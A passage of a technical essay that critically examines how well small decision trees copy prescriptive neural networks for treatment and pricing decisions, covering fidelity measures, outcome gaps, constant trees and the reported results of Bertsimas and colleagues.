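Local search guarantees only that no change to a single node would improve the tree, not that the tree is optimal. The greedy household tree, with its 160 errors, also met this condition. *The Voice of Optimization* therefore calls the resulting trees "near optimal". Sujichantararat writes that local search can't guarantee the best tree unless there are more random starts than local optima. Even that would not be enough, because many starts can lead to the same local optimum.

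These guarantees do not cover new patients or outcomes. The tree whose choices differ least often from the network's on the training records may differ more often on other records, and the few differences may be ones that lead to much worse outcomes.

### Is joint optimisation worth it?

On ordinary classification data, optimal trees are usually only modestly more accurate than greedy ones. Van der Linden and colleagues cite early comparisons in which optimal trees were 1–5% more accurate on new data, on average, than greedy trees of similar or larger size. If mirrored trees gained as many percentage points, they would agree with the network on 180 to 900 more of the roughly 18,000 spleen patients in the test half.

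The same range may not apply when a tree copies a network. A network's labels contain no random noise, so a better fit to the training records is more likely to reflect a real pattern in the prescriptions, which favours joint optimisation. But a greedy tree of depth 7 has plenty of levels left to make up for a bad first question, much as the greedy household tree could with one extra level.

In their preprint, Bertsimas and colleagues don't compare the mirrored trees with greedy trees fitted to the same labels, so their results can't show how much of the mirrored trees' agreement with the networks comes from joint optimisation. The abstract of the journal version describes the same use of optimal trees and doesn't mention a greedy alternative. The comparison would be quick, since a greedy tree takes seconds to fit.

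Newer solvers have made deeper trees feasible, but they have done less to change the likely gain in accuracy. Tu and Fan's heuristic runs faster than full-feature methods at depths 2 to 4, and it still returns trees at greater depths, where those methods run out of time or memory. On five datasets with equal computing budgets, its accuracy was comparable to that of the optimal-tree methods they tested, and sometimes higher. A good search therefore seems to matter more for accuracy than a proof of optimality. Tu and Fan also describe SPLIT, a 2025 compromise that optimises the upper levels of a tree exactly and fills in the lower ones greedily.

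### Asking the network for more labels

Bertsimas and colleagues fit each mirrored tree to the same records that trained its network, which for the liver data means at most 361 patients. A full tree of depth 7 would average fewer than three patients per leaf, far too few to locate the network's boundaries.

Fitting the tree requires only patients' features and the network's prescriptions, so a hospital could add patients to the tree's training data even if their outcomes are missing or they arrived after the study ended. It could also add made-up patients, because the network outputs a prescription for any set of features.

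Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) used this idea in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. Their algorithm fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the real records and then grows a tree from the top. At each node, it draws artificial inputs from this mixture that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node, labels them with the complex model, and uses the labels to choose the node's split. Real records get scarcer with every split, but the algorithm can draw as many artificial inputs at the bottom of the tree as at the top.

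The algorithm is greedy, however, so as the number of artificial inputs grows, its tree approaches the one that a greedy algorithm would build if it had the model's answer for every possible input. In the household example, that tree still starts with marriage. Adding labels therefore can't replace joint optimisation, which removes the errors that come from choosing questions one at a time. More labels are still needed to remove the errors that come from having few records.

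The artificial patients also have to be realistic. If a program draws every feature independently, it will produce intubated patients with perfect coma scores. The network never trained on such patients, so its prescriptions for them mean little, but the tree may use some of its few splits to reproduce those prescriptions. Extra patients also slow the fitting. With a million of them, the mixed-integer program for a tree of depth 7 would have 128 million zᵢₜ variables.

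### When copying is easier than learning

Querying the network can make a hard problem easy. Suppose the strawberry data has 50 yes-or-no features, and the network sets the price at $5.00 when an odd number of five particular features are "yes". If the features are independent and evenly split, no combination of fewer than five features helps predict the price. A search that tries sets of features one by one would have 2.1 million sets of five to consider. With access to the network, an analyst can take one household, change each feature in turn and see whether the price changes. This identifies all five features in 51 queries, one for the original household and one for each change.

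A tree can be large even when the features are known. A tree needs 32 leaves to reproduce this rule exactly, because changing any of the five answers changes the price.

*Towards a Theory of Model Distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) develops a general theory of such advantages. In the standard theory of learning, an algorithm receives random labelled examples and must find a model that is probably approximately correct. In this version, the algorithm also receives the teacher itself, including its weights, and must find a simpler model that approximates the teacher. The paper proves that this can take far fewer resources than learning from scratch.

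No known polynomial-time algorithm learns decision trees in general from random examples. Boix-Adserà shows that a network that implicitly computes a tree can be converted into one efficiently if its internal values encode the tree's intermediate conditions in a simple way. For the household tree, a weighted sum of the network's internal values would have to indicate whether the condition "homeowner and 45 or under" holds. An algorithm can then test which conditions the network represents, extend only those, and assemble them into a tree.

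This result doesn't cover mirrored trees as Bertsimas and colleagues fit them, because they use the network's final prescriptions and ignore its internal values. The result also assumes that a reasonably small tree matches the network. Training a prescriptive network doesn't encourage this, since the objective rewards good estimated outcomes however complicated the boundaries between treatments become.

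## How fidelity is measured and what it misses

Fidelity, the standard measure of how well a tree copies a network, is the share of people for whom the two prescribe the same treatment. If the tree and the network agree on 920 of 1,000 people, fidelity is 92%.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this measure in 1996 to test TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a neural network. They tried it on four classification problems and limited each tree to 15 questions, as many as a full tree of depth 4 holds. (A TREPAN question can be more complex than an ordinary one, for example whether at least two of three conditions hold.) On records that neither model had trained on, the results were:

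| Problem | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoter regions in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Fidelity is different from accuracy. In the promoter row, the tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of the examples, but its accuracy was only 3 points lower. A stretch of DNA either is a promoter or isn't, so exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. The 3-point gap therefore means that the tree was right in about 40% of the disagreements.

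That calculation needs the correct answers, which nobody has for prescriptions. The closest available thing is the outcome matrix, which fidelity ignores.

### Agreement on new patients

Craven and Shavlik measured agreement on test records because the algorithm chooses the tree for its agreement on the training records. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines fidelity as the share of a given set of examples on which the tree and the model agree, and probabilistic fidelity as the chance that they agree on a new example from the same population. A hospital that wants to use the tree on new patients needs to know its probabilistic fidelity.

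When few patients reach a node, the tree's agreement with the network can be much higher on the training records than on new patients. Suppose six patients reach a node, and the network prescribes surgery for three of them. The records also contain 100 yes-or-no features unrelated to the network's choice, each as likely to be "yes" as "no". The chance that any given one of these features separates the two groups perfectly is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 96%. The tree will probably split on such a feature, and its agreement at that node will then be 100% on the training records but about 50% on new patients.

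Although the network's labels contain no random noise, the tree has still matched six of them with a feature that the network doesn't use.

Held-out agreement is easy to measure because the analyst only has to run both models on the test half and count how often their prescriptions match. This requires no outcome data and no assumptions about confounding. The estimate is also fairly precise, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points for the 92% agreement on roughly 18,000 spleen patients in the test half, and about 4 points for the 84% agreement on 361 liver patients.

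For the strawberry data, the test records have to come from households that the tree has not seen. The data has about 39 shopping trips per household, and the network may prescribe the same price on all of a household's trips. If an analyst splits the data by trip, nearly every household will have trips in both halves, and the test half will mostly measure agreement on households that the tree was trained on.

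### Agreement on each treatment

A single agreement rate can hide the complete loss of a rare treatment. Here is an invented example with 1,000 spleen patients:

| Network prescribes | Patients | Tree: observation | Tree: angioembolization | Tree: splenectomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 850 | 840 | 10 | 0 | 98.8% |
| Angioembolization | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Splenectomy | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

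The tree recommends the same treatment as the network for 920 of 1,000 patients, so its fidelity is 92%. But the tree never recommends removing the spleen, which the network recommends for 50 patients.

The mirrored tree for spleen injuries that Bertsimas and colleagues publish prescribes only observation and angioembolization. Either the network never prescribed splenectomy or the tree dropped it, and the overall agreement rate doesn't show which. Both are plausible, because the 25 spleen networks used 81.33% of the three treatments on average, or 61 out of a possible 75. If every network used at least two treatments, 11 used all three and 14 left one out.

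The table can also be read by column. The tree prescribes angioembolization for 130 patients, and the network prescribes it for 80 of them, or 62%. A doctor who sees that the tree prescribes angioembolization and wants to know how likely the network is to do the same needs this figure, not the 80% in the last column.

Agreement can also vary between leaves. TREPAN uses this variation to choose which node to split next. It multiplies the share of people who reach each node by the disagreement rate there, then splits the node with the highest product. A leaf with 40% of the patients and 98% agreement adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall disagreement rate, while a leaf with 1% of the patients and 50% agreement adds 0.5. The second leaf barely affects the overall rate, but the tree disagrees with the network for half the patients in it.

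The simplest check on an agreement rate is to compare it with the rate for a rule that gives everyone the network's most common prescription. In the example, prescribing observation for everyone matches the network on 85% of patients. The tree reduces the disagreements from 150 to 80, or by 47%. The objective for fitting the tree already includes this comparison, because it divides the tree's errors by those of a tree with no splits.

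Cohen's kappa is a more common correction. It asks how far agreement exceeds what two unrelated rules would reach if they prescribed each treatment as often as the network and the tree do:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The network prescribes observation for 85% of patients and the tree for 87%, and the shares for angioembolization are 10% and 13%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.85 × 0.87 + 0.10 × 0.13 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.7525, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.7525) / 0.2475 = 0.68. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a kappa of at least 0.8, as one of four tests, for a simple rule to count as a faithful stand-in for a model. The example tree would fail this test despite agreeing with the network on 92% of patients.

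Bastani, Kim and Bastani used another measure, the F1 score, for two-class problems in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. For a given treatment, it is twice the number of patients who get that treatment from both models, divided by the sum of the number who get it from the network and the number who get it from the tree. In the example, the score for angioembolization is 160 / 230 = 0.70. The score for splenectomy is zero, which makes the problem obvious.

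### What the disagreements cost

All of these measures still treat every disagreement on a given treatment as equally bad. *DeforestVis* (2023), which describes a tool for explaining models with one-question trees, warns that accuracy-type fidelity measures may be inadequate when classes are imbalanced or when some errors are more serious than others. Kappa and per-treatment agreement help with imbalance, but we need the outcome matrix to account for how serious each error is.

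The outcome gap is the difference in average estimated outcome between the tree's prescriptions and the network's. When lower outcomes are better, a positive gap means that the tree does worse:

outcome gap = (1/n) Σᵢ [Γ(i, tree's treatment) − Γ(i, network's treatment)]

If the tree and the network prescribe the same treatment for person i, the two entries are the same and the difference is zero. Only the people on whom they disagree contribute to the sum, so

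outcome gap = (disagreement rate) × (average difference among people on whom they disagree)

The disagreement rate is 1 minus fidelity. Fidelity therefore supplies one of the two factors and contains no information about the other.

The average difference can't exceed the largest difference, which gives a bound:

size of the outcome gap ≤ (1 − fidelity) × (largest difference between two treatments for one person)

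For the strawberry prices, expected revenue per trip is always between $0 and $5. If the tree disagrees with the network on 2% of trips, the gap in average expected revenue is at most 2% of $5, or 10 cents a trip. It is probably much smaller. The household from earlier brings in $1.00 on average at one price and $1.25 at another. If every disagreement cost 25 cents, the gap would be half a cent a trip.

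The bound is less useful for mortality. True risks lie between 0 and 1, so 92% agreement guarantees only that the tree's prescriptions raise mortality by at most 8 percentage points, which is too large an increase to be reassuring. The bound is even looser with doubly robust estimates, which can exceed 1. If one row contains entries of 3.10 and 0.30, the largest difference is at least 2.80 and, at the same agreement, the bound is at least 0.22. Analysts should calculate the gap itself instead of relying on the bound.

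The estimated gap can also be noisy, because it depends only on the patients on whom the models disagree. If the tree and network disagree on 57 of 361 patients, changing a single entry for one of those 57 from 0.30 to 3.10 shifts the gap by 2.80 / 361, or about 0.8 percentage points of mortality.

The four-patient matrix shows how fidelity and outcomes can point in opposite directions. Suppose that training has fully succeeded and the network gives each patient the treatment with the lowest entry. Its prescriptions are 2, 2, 3 and 2, with a total of 1.86. A tree with no questions has three options:

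| Rule | Agrees with the network | Total outcome | Outcome gap per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 for everyone | 0 of 4 | 2.18 | 0.0800 |
| Treatment 2 for everyone | 3 of 4 | 1.95 | 0.0225 |
| Treatment 3 for everyone | 1 of 4 | 1.93 | 0.0175 |

Giving everyone treatment 2 has the highest fidelity, 75%, so the tree-fitting algorithm would select it. But giving everyone treatment 3 has a better total, despite a fidelity of 25%. Treatment 2 is a mistake only for patient 3, and that mistake worsens the total by 0.09. Treatment 3 is a mistake for the other three patients, but those mistakes worsen the total by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01, or 0.07 altogether.

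The bound holds in both cases. For treatment 2 it is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225, which equals the gap because there is only one disagreement. For treatment 3 it is 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03, well above the actual gap of 0.0175.

A tree can outperform an imperfect network by disagreeing with it. Partway through training, the network in the earlier example prescribed treatment 2 for everyone. A tree that copies it perfectly has a fidelity of 100% and a total of 1.95, while a tree that prescribes treatment 3 for everyone has a fidelity of zero but a better total of 1.93.

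Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, study a related loss, which arises when an analyst fits a treatment rule to a stand-in outcome, such as clicks instead of purchases. They compare that rule with the best possible one, so their loss can never be negative. The outcome gap can be negative because it is measured against the network, which is not the best possible rule.

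Their paper also gives a reason not to replace agreement with correlation. In one constructed example, the stand-in and the real outcome can have a correlation of 0.94, mostly because both depend on the same feature of the person. But the treatment raises the stand-in and lowers the real outcome for everyone, so the rule fitted to the stand-in treats everyone when the best rule would treat no one.

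### Close copies and good copies in real data

Acharva and Yener (2026), in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints*, measured both agreement and outcomes on held-out records. In one experiment, a complex model estimated how much each of 190 people with obesity would reduce their risk of diabetes by no longer being obese, and picked the 133 with the most to gain. A decision tree with at most 12 leaves learned to copy the estimates and made its own 133 picks. Acharva and Yener did this with two different teachers:

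| Teacher | Picks shared by tree and teacher | Same decision, of 190 people | Estimated share without diabetes: teacher | Estimated share without diabetes: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian causal forest | 122 of 133 | 88% | 79.01% | 78.44% |
| Causal forest | 114 of 133 | 80% | 78.58% | 78.54% |

(They report the overlap as the number of people picked by both models divided by the number picked by either, which is 0.847 and 0.750. The first two columns of figures follow from that.)

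The estimated outcome was 0.57 percentage points worse than the teacher's for the tree that agreed with its teacher more often, and 0.04 points worse for the tree that agreed less often. Neither loss is statistically significant, and with 303 people in the evaluation the confidence intervals are more than 12 points wide, so I wouldn't conclude that trees with lower agreement are better. But choosing between these two trees by their agreement rates would have been a mistake. Across all the experiments on real data, every tree's estimated outcome was within 1.1 percentage points of its teacher's, even though agreement ranged from 0.738 to 0.937.

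One likely reason is that many disagreements have little effect on the average benefit. Acharva and Yener also checked whether teacher and student ranked people in the same order, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Over all 190 people, the four students in the obesity experiment scored between 0.68 and 0.73. Among people close to the cutoff for being picked, they scored between −0.15 and 0.12, which is hardly better than random, though these scores are rough because the group contains only about 19 people. People close to the cutoff have similar estimated benefits, so swapping one for another changes the average very little.

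The same should be true of a well-trained prescriptive network. Its boundary between two treatments runs through patients for whom both have about the same estimated outcome, like patient 4, for whom treatments 2 and 3 differ by 0.01. A tree that puts the boundary in slightly the wrong place loses fidelity but barely worsens outcomes. The disagreements that matter most are far from the boundary, such as those over a small group of patients with an unusual combination of features for whom one treatment is much better. A small tree can easily miss such a group, and the loss in fidelity may be tiny.

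Copies of game-playing systems show the same mismatch between agreement and performance. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes one copy that played badly despite 82.9% agreement with its original, and another that beat its original with only 54.7% agreement.

### The reported agreement rates

Bertsimas and colleagues report the following agreement rates between mirrored trees and their networks. Each is an average over 25 trees, and the last column is the standard deviation across the five random divisions of the data:

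| Decision | Agreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry price | 98.0% | 0.8 |
| Aortic balloon for bleeding | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| Spleen treatment | 92.0% | 1.7 |
| Diabetes drugs | 91.5% | 3.1 |
| Liver surgery | 87.7% | 3.5 |
| Liver surgery, with notes | 84.1% | 3.1 |
| Heart valve | 79.0% | 3.1 |
| Heart valve, with notes | 75.7% | 0.7 |

All eight agreement rates were measured on training data. The preprint reports no held-out rates alongside them, and the abstract of the 2026 journal version gives no agreement rates. Agreement is probably lower on new patients, and the drop is likely largest for the liver trees, which were trained on the fewest patients.

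The estimated outcomes, however, come from the test half, so they and the agreement rates describe different patients. We therefore can't divide one by the other to find out how much a typical disagreement worsens outcomes.

The rates are also hard to compare because the preprint doesn't report how often each network gave its most common prescription. On average, the diabetes networks used only about two of 13 drug combinations. If a network uses two, it gives one of them to at least half of the patients, so a rule that always prescribes that combination would agree with the network at least half the time, and perhaps much more often.

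The heart valve prescription has two options, so a constant rule that always picks the network's more common choice disagrees with the network on at most 50% of patients. The trees fitted with notes disagree on 24.3%, so they remove at most about half of the constant rule's disagreements. The share is smaller if the networks strongly favoured one valve.

The valve networks also disagree with one another. If a share p of the 25 networks chooses the first valve for a patient, the variance of the choices is p(1 − p), and the probability that two randomly picked networks disagree on that patient is about 2p(1 − p), twice the variance. The average standard deviation of 0.42 therefore implies that two random networks disagree on at least 35% of patients. For the liver networks with notes, the standard deviation of 0.32 implies at least 20%, compared with 15.9% for the trees. So a tree appears to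 be closer to its own network than a second network would be. The comparison somewhat favors the trees, because their figures come from training records and the networks' figures cover all the data. Still, it suggests that some of the network behavior the valve trees fail to copy is specific to one training run and may not be worth copying.

High agreement rates can also hide disagreement about the patients whose care would change. The balloon network would change the doctors' decision for 15.7% of patients, and the tree disagrees with the network on 3.1% of the training patients. If all of those disagreements fell among the patients whose care would change, the tree would miss about a fifth of the network's changes, and if none did, it would miss no changes but add some of its own. *NN2Rules* (2022), which describes a way to extract rules from networks, reports agreement separately on the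 cases that the network gets wrong, because people often use explanations to find errors. Nobody can identify those cases for a prescription policy, but anyone with the records could report agreement separately for the patients whose treatment would change.

### Trees that give everyone the same treatment

Bertsimas and colleagues mention that some of their liver trees prescribed only one treatment, although most prescribed both. They also report the average share of the available treatments that a model uses, which is 76% for liver trees fitted with notes. A tree that prescribes one of the two treatments has a share of 50%, and a tree that prescribes both has a share of 100%, so about 48% of the trees fitted with notes prescribed only one.

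There are two treatments, surgery and no surgery, so 25 trees could use at most 50 in total, counting each treatment once per tree. They used 76% of these, or 38. Since every tree uses at least one treatment, 13 trees must have prescribed both, and each of the other 12 prescribed the same treatment for every patient.

The same calculation gives seven constant trees out of 25 for the liver trees fitted without notes, which used 86% of the treatments. For the valve trees, it gives one constant tree among those fitted with notes and none among those fitted without them.

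The 12 constant trees change the meaning of the 84.1% agreement rate. A constant tree prescribes one treatment for every patient, so it agrees with its network exactly as often as the network prescribes that treatment. If its agreement rate is 84%, the network prescribes the other treatment for the remaining 16% of training patients, or about 57 of 361, and the tree disagrees with the network on all of them. Its kappa is zero, and it removes none of the disagreements that would remain from always predicting the network's most common treatment. It also contains no splits, so it doesn't show how the network chooses between operating and not operating.

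The 84.1% is an average over both kinds of tree, and the preprint doesn't report them separately. If the 13 trees that prescribe both treatments agreed with their networks perfectly, the 12 constant ones would need an average of only 67% to produce the same figure. If the two groups had similar averages, the 13 real trees might have copied a good deal or very little, depending on how one-sided their networks were. (The liver tree that Bertsimas and colleagues publish splits on two of the numbers derived from the notes, so it is presumably one of the 13.)

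Constant trees can arise even when the fitting algorithm works as intended. With 361 patients and a network that recommends one treatment far more often than any other, a split may remove a few disagreements on the training records but none on the validation records. The analyst then raises the penalty α until the split disappears. The resulting tree has no splits, and it is the best choice when trees are judged by overall agreement.

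They also overstate the trees' consistency. The average standard deviation of a patient's prescriptions was 0.10 across the 25 liver trees with notes, compared with 0.32 across the networks. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this difference to the trees using simpler rules, probably because they failed to capture the networks' complexity. Twelve of the 25 trees used the simplest possible rule, giving every patient the same prescription. Even so, the liver trees had better estimated outcomes on the test half than the networks they copied.

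## How much of the outcome gain survives in the tree

On three of the four datasets without clinical notes, the mirrored trees' prescriptions have almost the same estimated outcomes as the networks'. On the fourth, the spleen data, the trees lose about 30% of the networks' gain.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested six decisions:

| Decision | Records | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes drugs | 58,200 | Combinations of insulin, metformin and other oral drugs | Hemoglobin A1C |
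| Strawberry price | 97,295 | Prices from $2 to $5 | Revenue |
| Spleen treatment | 35,954 | Observation, angioembolization or splenectomy | Death |
| Aortic balloon | 9,998 | Balloon or no balloon | Death |
| Heart valve | 2,127 | Two valve models | Need for a pacemaker |
| Liver surgery | 722 | Surgery or no surgery | Death |

The diabetes records come from Boston Medical Center and cover 1999 to 2014. Doctors inflate the aortic balloon, also called REBOA, inside the body's main artery to limit bleeding.

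Each score is an average over all 25 models of a kind, measured with the test half's outcome matrix.

The score is the estimated improvement, which is the relative change in estimated outcome when a policy replaces the treatments actually given. For example, a 10% improvement in mortality would lower an estimated death rate of 20% to 18%.

### The 2026 results

The most recent figures come from slides for *C05 Modeling*, an MIT graduate course on multimodal AI that Bertsimas co-teaches. MIT scheduled the session on prescriptive modeling for April 7, 2026.

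| Decision | Network | Mirrored tree | Policy tree | Share of the network's gain that the mirrored tree keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes drugs | 3.15% | 3.06% | 2.55% | 97% |
| Strawberry price | 110.88% | 110.22% | 106.58% | 99% |
| Spleen treatment | 13.52% | 9.47% | 12.98% | 70% |
| Aortic balloon | 17.87% | 18.09% | 17.17% | 101% |

The policy trees, trained directly on the outcome matrix, did slightly worse than the mirrored trees on three datasets but clearly better on the spleen data, where they kept 96% of the network's gain. Small trees can therefore keep most of the gain on the spleen data, so the mirrored trees' loss there was not due to the limits of a small tree.

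The trees agreed with the networks on about 92% of training records in both the spleen and diabetes datasets, but the spleen trees lost 30% of the outcome gain, while the diabetes trees lost 3%.

If the estimated death rate under actual care in the spleen data were 10%, the network's prescriptions would lower it to 8.65% and the tree's to 9.05%, a difference of about four deaths per 1,000 patients. If the tree also disagreed with the network on 8% of the test patients, those four deaths would occur among 80 people, and the tree's prescriptions would raise their risk of death by an average of 5 percentage points compared with the network's.

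If the average A1C in the diabetes data were 8, the network would lower it by 0.25 and the tree by 0.24. They disagree on 8.5% of patients, so the difference averages less than 0.1 per disagreement, and laboratories usually report A1C only to the nearest 0.1.

So the spleen trees and networks seem to disagree about patients for whom the choice matters, while the diabetes ones disagree mostly over drug combinations with similar estimated results. Splenectomy, which the published spleen tree never prescribes, may explain the difference. If the networks prescribed it for a few patients who would benefit greatly, a tree that omitted it would agree with them almost as often but could lose many of the lives they save. Testing this would require a table of outcomes by treatment, with the disagreements listed separately.

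### The preprint's figures

The January 2025 preprint contains an earlier set of results, with two further methods. Regress and compare trains one model to predict the outcome from a person's features and treatment, tries each treatment in turn, and picks the one with the best prediction. A causal forest averages many trees, each grown to find groups of people who respond differently to treatment. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five divisions of the data:

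| Method | Diabetes drugs | Strawberry price | Spleen treatment | Aortic balloon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regress and compare | 2.00 ± 0.25 | 94.17 ± 6.25 | 8.03 ± 2.24 | −17.80 ± 27.91 |
| Causal forest | 2.50 ± 0.69 | 98.68 ± 5.98 | −4.84 ± 13.14 | −4.82 ± 3.18 |
| Policy tree | 1.72 ± 1.53 | 106.58 ± 5.33 | 16.41 ± 3.15 | 10.79 ± 4.34 |
| Network | 4.01 ± 0.90 | 110.88 ± 5.91 | 20.47 ± 1.68 | 10.22 ± 4.55 |
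| Mirrored tree | 3.93 ± 1.21 | 110.22 ± 6.94 | 15.72 ± 6.01 | 10.21 ± 5.03 |

Bertsimas and colleagues report that using the tree loses an average of 1.38 percentage points of improvement. The losses are 0.08 points for diabetes, 0.66 for strawberries, 4.75 for the spleen and 0.01 for the balloon. The spleen accounts for 86% of the total, and without it the average loss is 0.25 points.

The average is also hard to interpret because it mixes units. A point of improvement is 1% of the average A1C in one dataset, 1% of a shop's revenue in another, and 1% of a death rate in the other two. The preprint's description, "little cost to performance", is fair for only three of the four datasets.

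The strawberry figures are the same in the preprint and the 2026 version, but the others changed a lot. The network's improvement fell from 20.47% to 13.52% on the spleen data and rose from 10.22% to 17.87% on the balloon data. In the preprint, the diabetes network improved A1C by more than twice as much as the policy tree did, but in the 2026 version its improvement is only about a quarter larger. On the balloon data, the policy tree was slightly ahead of the network in the preprint and is now slightly behind both the network and the mirrored tree.

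The figures for the two datasets with notes changed between the preprint and the 2026 journal version, rising for valves and falling for liver injuries. The preprint's abstract gives a 32% reduction in complications for valves and a reduction of over 40% in deaths for liver injuries. In the journal abstract, Bertsimas and colleagues report improvements of over 40% for valves and 25% for liver injuries, which match the slides' 42.89% and 25.25%. They describe these as improvements in "estimated outcome rewards", whereas the preprint used complication and mortality rates.

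The three tabular datasets whose figures changed all use doubly robust estimates, while the strawberry data uses the direct method. A change in how the doubly robust estimates were computed would explain this pattern, but so would new data processing or retuned networks.

Whatever the cause, the spleen network's result changed by about four times its standard deviation between the preprint and 2026. The standard deviations measure how much the results vary when the same analysis runs on different halves of the data. They don't cover choices in the analysis itself, which evidently matter more here. The comparison between each network and its mirrored tree was much more stable. The spleen tree kept 77% of the network's gain in the preprint and 70% in 2026, and the other three trees kept at least 97% both times.

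### Is the spleen loss larger than the noise?

In the preprint, the spleen trees' average improvement was 4.75 points below the networks', with standard deviations of 6.01 for the trees and 1.68 for the networks. Because both used the same five divisions, the best test would compare them within each division. The preprint doesn't report these differences, but their standard deviation must be at least 6.01 − 1.68 = 4.33, which is the value if the trees' and networks' improvements were perfectly correlated across divisions.

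In that most favourable case, the standard error of the average difference is 4.33 / √5 = 1.94, so the loss is 2.45 standard errors from zero. With only five divisions, significance at the usual 5% level requires 2.78. The loss therefore can't be significant by this test, whatever the individual results were. The test also overstates significance, because the five divisions reuse the same patients and so vary less than five new datasets would.

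The losses on the other three datasets are even further from significance. For diabetes, the same calculation gives at most 0.6 standard errors.

A loss that fails this test can still be real, and 4.75 points is the best estimate from those data. The trees' larger standard deviation is a separate problem for a hospital, which would use only one tree. Judging by these figures, one tree might keep nearly all of the network's gain while another, fitted to a different half of the same records, might lose most of it.

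### Valves and livers

For the valve and liver data, the preprint has results for networks with and without clinical notes. Bertsimas and colleagues scored each network twice, once with outcomes estimated from the tabular features alone and once with outcomes estimated from the features and the notes:

| Decision | Network's inputs | Outcomes estimated from | Network | Mirrored tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
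| Heart valve | Features | Features | 3.41 ± 5.06 | 4.84 ± 6.24 |
| Heart valve | Features | Features and notes | 20.50 ± 3.86 | 21.33 ± 10.43 |
| Heart valve | Features and notes | Features | 8.66 ± 6.80 | 10.10 ± 9.02 |
| Heart valve | Features and notes | Features and notes | 32.15 ± 7.52 | 34.50 ± 9.79 |
| Liver surgery | Features | Features | 16.34 ± 10.09 | 24.86 ± 9.94 |
| Liver surgery | Features | Features and notes | 25.32 ± 5.10 | 37.46 ± 5.87 |
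| Liver surgery | Features and notes | Features | 32.50 ± 12.40 | 34.96 ± 6.80 |
| Liver surgery | Features and notes | Features and notes | 40.30 ± 14.70 | 45.11 ± 4.18 |

The mirrored tree is ahead of its network in all eight rows. This is weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be, because every tree appears in two rows and all the rows for a decision share the same patients. The valve differences are at most 2.4 points, well within the noise. The largest liver difference, 12.1 points, is the only one of the eight that would pass the significance test above if the trees' and networks' results were uncorrelated across divisions.

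Of the 25 liver trees with notes, 12 prescribed the same treatment for everyone. If those 12 had achieved no improvement, the other 13 would have had to cut estimated deaths by 87% on average for the average across all 25 to reach 45.11%. That isn't believable, so giving everyone the same treatment must achieve a good part of the estimated gain. The preprint doesn't report which treatment that was. If it was no surgery, part of the gain could be illusory, because surgeons tend to operate on the sickest patients and the estimates may not fully correct for that.

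The results for all six datasets should include the best single treatment as a baseline. In the septic shock study, giving every patient the same strategy did about as well as the tree. If a network improves mortality by 40% and the best constant rule improves it by 38%, little of the network's gain comes from tailoring treatment to individual patients.

In these data, the choice of estimator affects the measured gain far more than the choice between network and tree. The valve networks without notes improve outcomes by 3.41% under one estimator and by 20.50% under the other. The prescriptions and test patients are the same in both cases, and only the method of filling in unobserved outcomes differs. For the networks with notes, the figures are 8.66% and 32.15%, and the preprint's abstract uses the larger one.

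If the tabular features captured every reason for choosing one valve over the other, the two estimators should approach the same answer given enough patients. So either the notes contain reasons that the features miss, or the test half is too small, and both are plausible. Doctors choose valves partly from scans, and the notes include radiology reports of those scans, which favours the estimator that uses the notes. But the test half has only about 1,060 patients. At the pacemaker rates of 7–18% after the procedure that Bertsimas and colleagues cite, it would include only about 75 to 190 pacemaker cases with which to estimate how dozens of features and two valves affect the risk.

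### What the improvement figure measures

The preprint defines the average improvement with this formula, where tᵢ is the treatment that person i actually received:

improvement = Σᵢ |Γ(i, prescribed treatment) − Γ(i, tᵢ)| / Σᵢ Γ(i, tᵢ)

The vertical bars drop the sign of each difference, so a policy gets the same credit for harming a patient as for helping one. Suppose the four patients from the earlier example actually received treatments 1, 2, 3 and 1, with estimated outcomes of 0.82, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.53, where lower is better. A policy that gives everyone treatment 2 helps patient 1 by 0.06, makes no difference to patient 2, harms patient 3 by 0.09 and helps patient 4 by 0.09. The net gain is 0.06 out of 2.01, or 3%, but the printed formula adds 0.06, 0.09 and 0.09 and gives 12%.

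Bertsimas and colleagues almost certainly didn't calculate their results this way. With absolute values, the score can't be negative when the denominator is positive, but the preprint has negative scores for the causal forests and for regress and compare. The formula is probably a misprint for one that keeps the sign.

The baseline has a less obvious problem. It uses each person's matrix entry for the treatment they received instead of their recorded outcome. Doubly robust entries for a treatment are reliable only when averaged over everyone with the same features, including people who got another treatment. The baseline leaves out those people's entries, which would balance the correction in the entries it keeps.

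Suppose 1,000 patients have identical features, 250 had angioembolization and 750 had observation, and the true risk of death is 0.40 either way. The outcome model correctly predicts 0.40 for observation but predicts only 0.30 for angioembolization. As calculated earlier, the angioembolization entries average 0.70 among the 250 who had it and 0.30 among the rest, which gives the correct 0.40 overall. But the baseline uses the angioembolization entries only for those 250, and uses the observation entries, which average 0.40, for the other 750. It is therefore (250 × 0.70 + 750 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 0.475, higher than the true death rate of 0.40.

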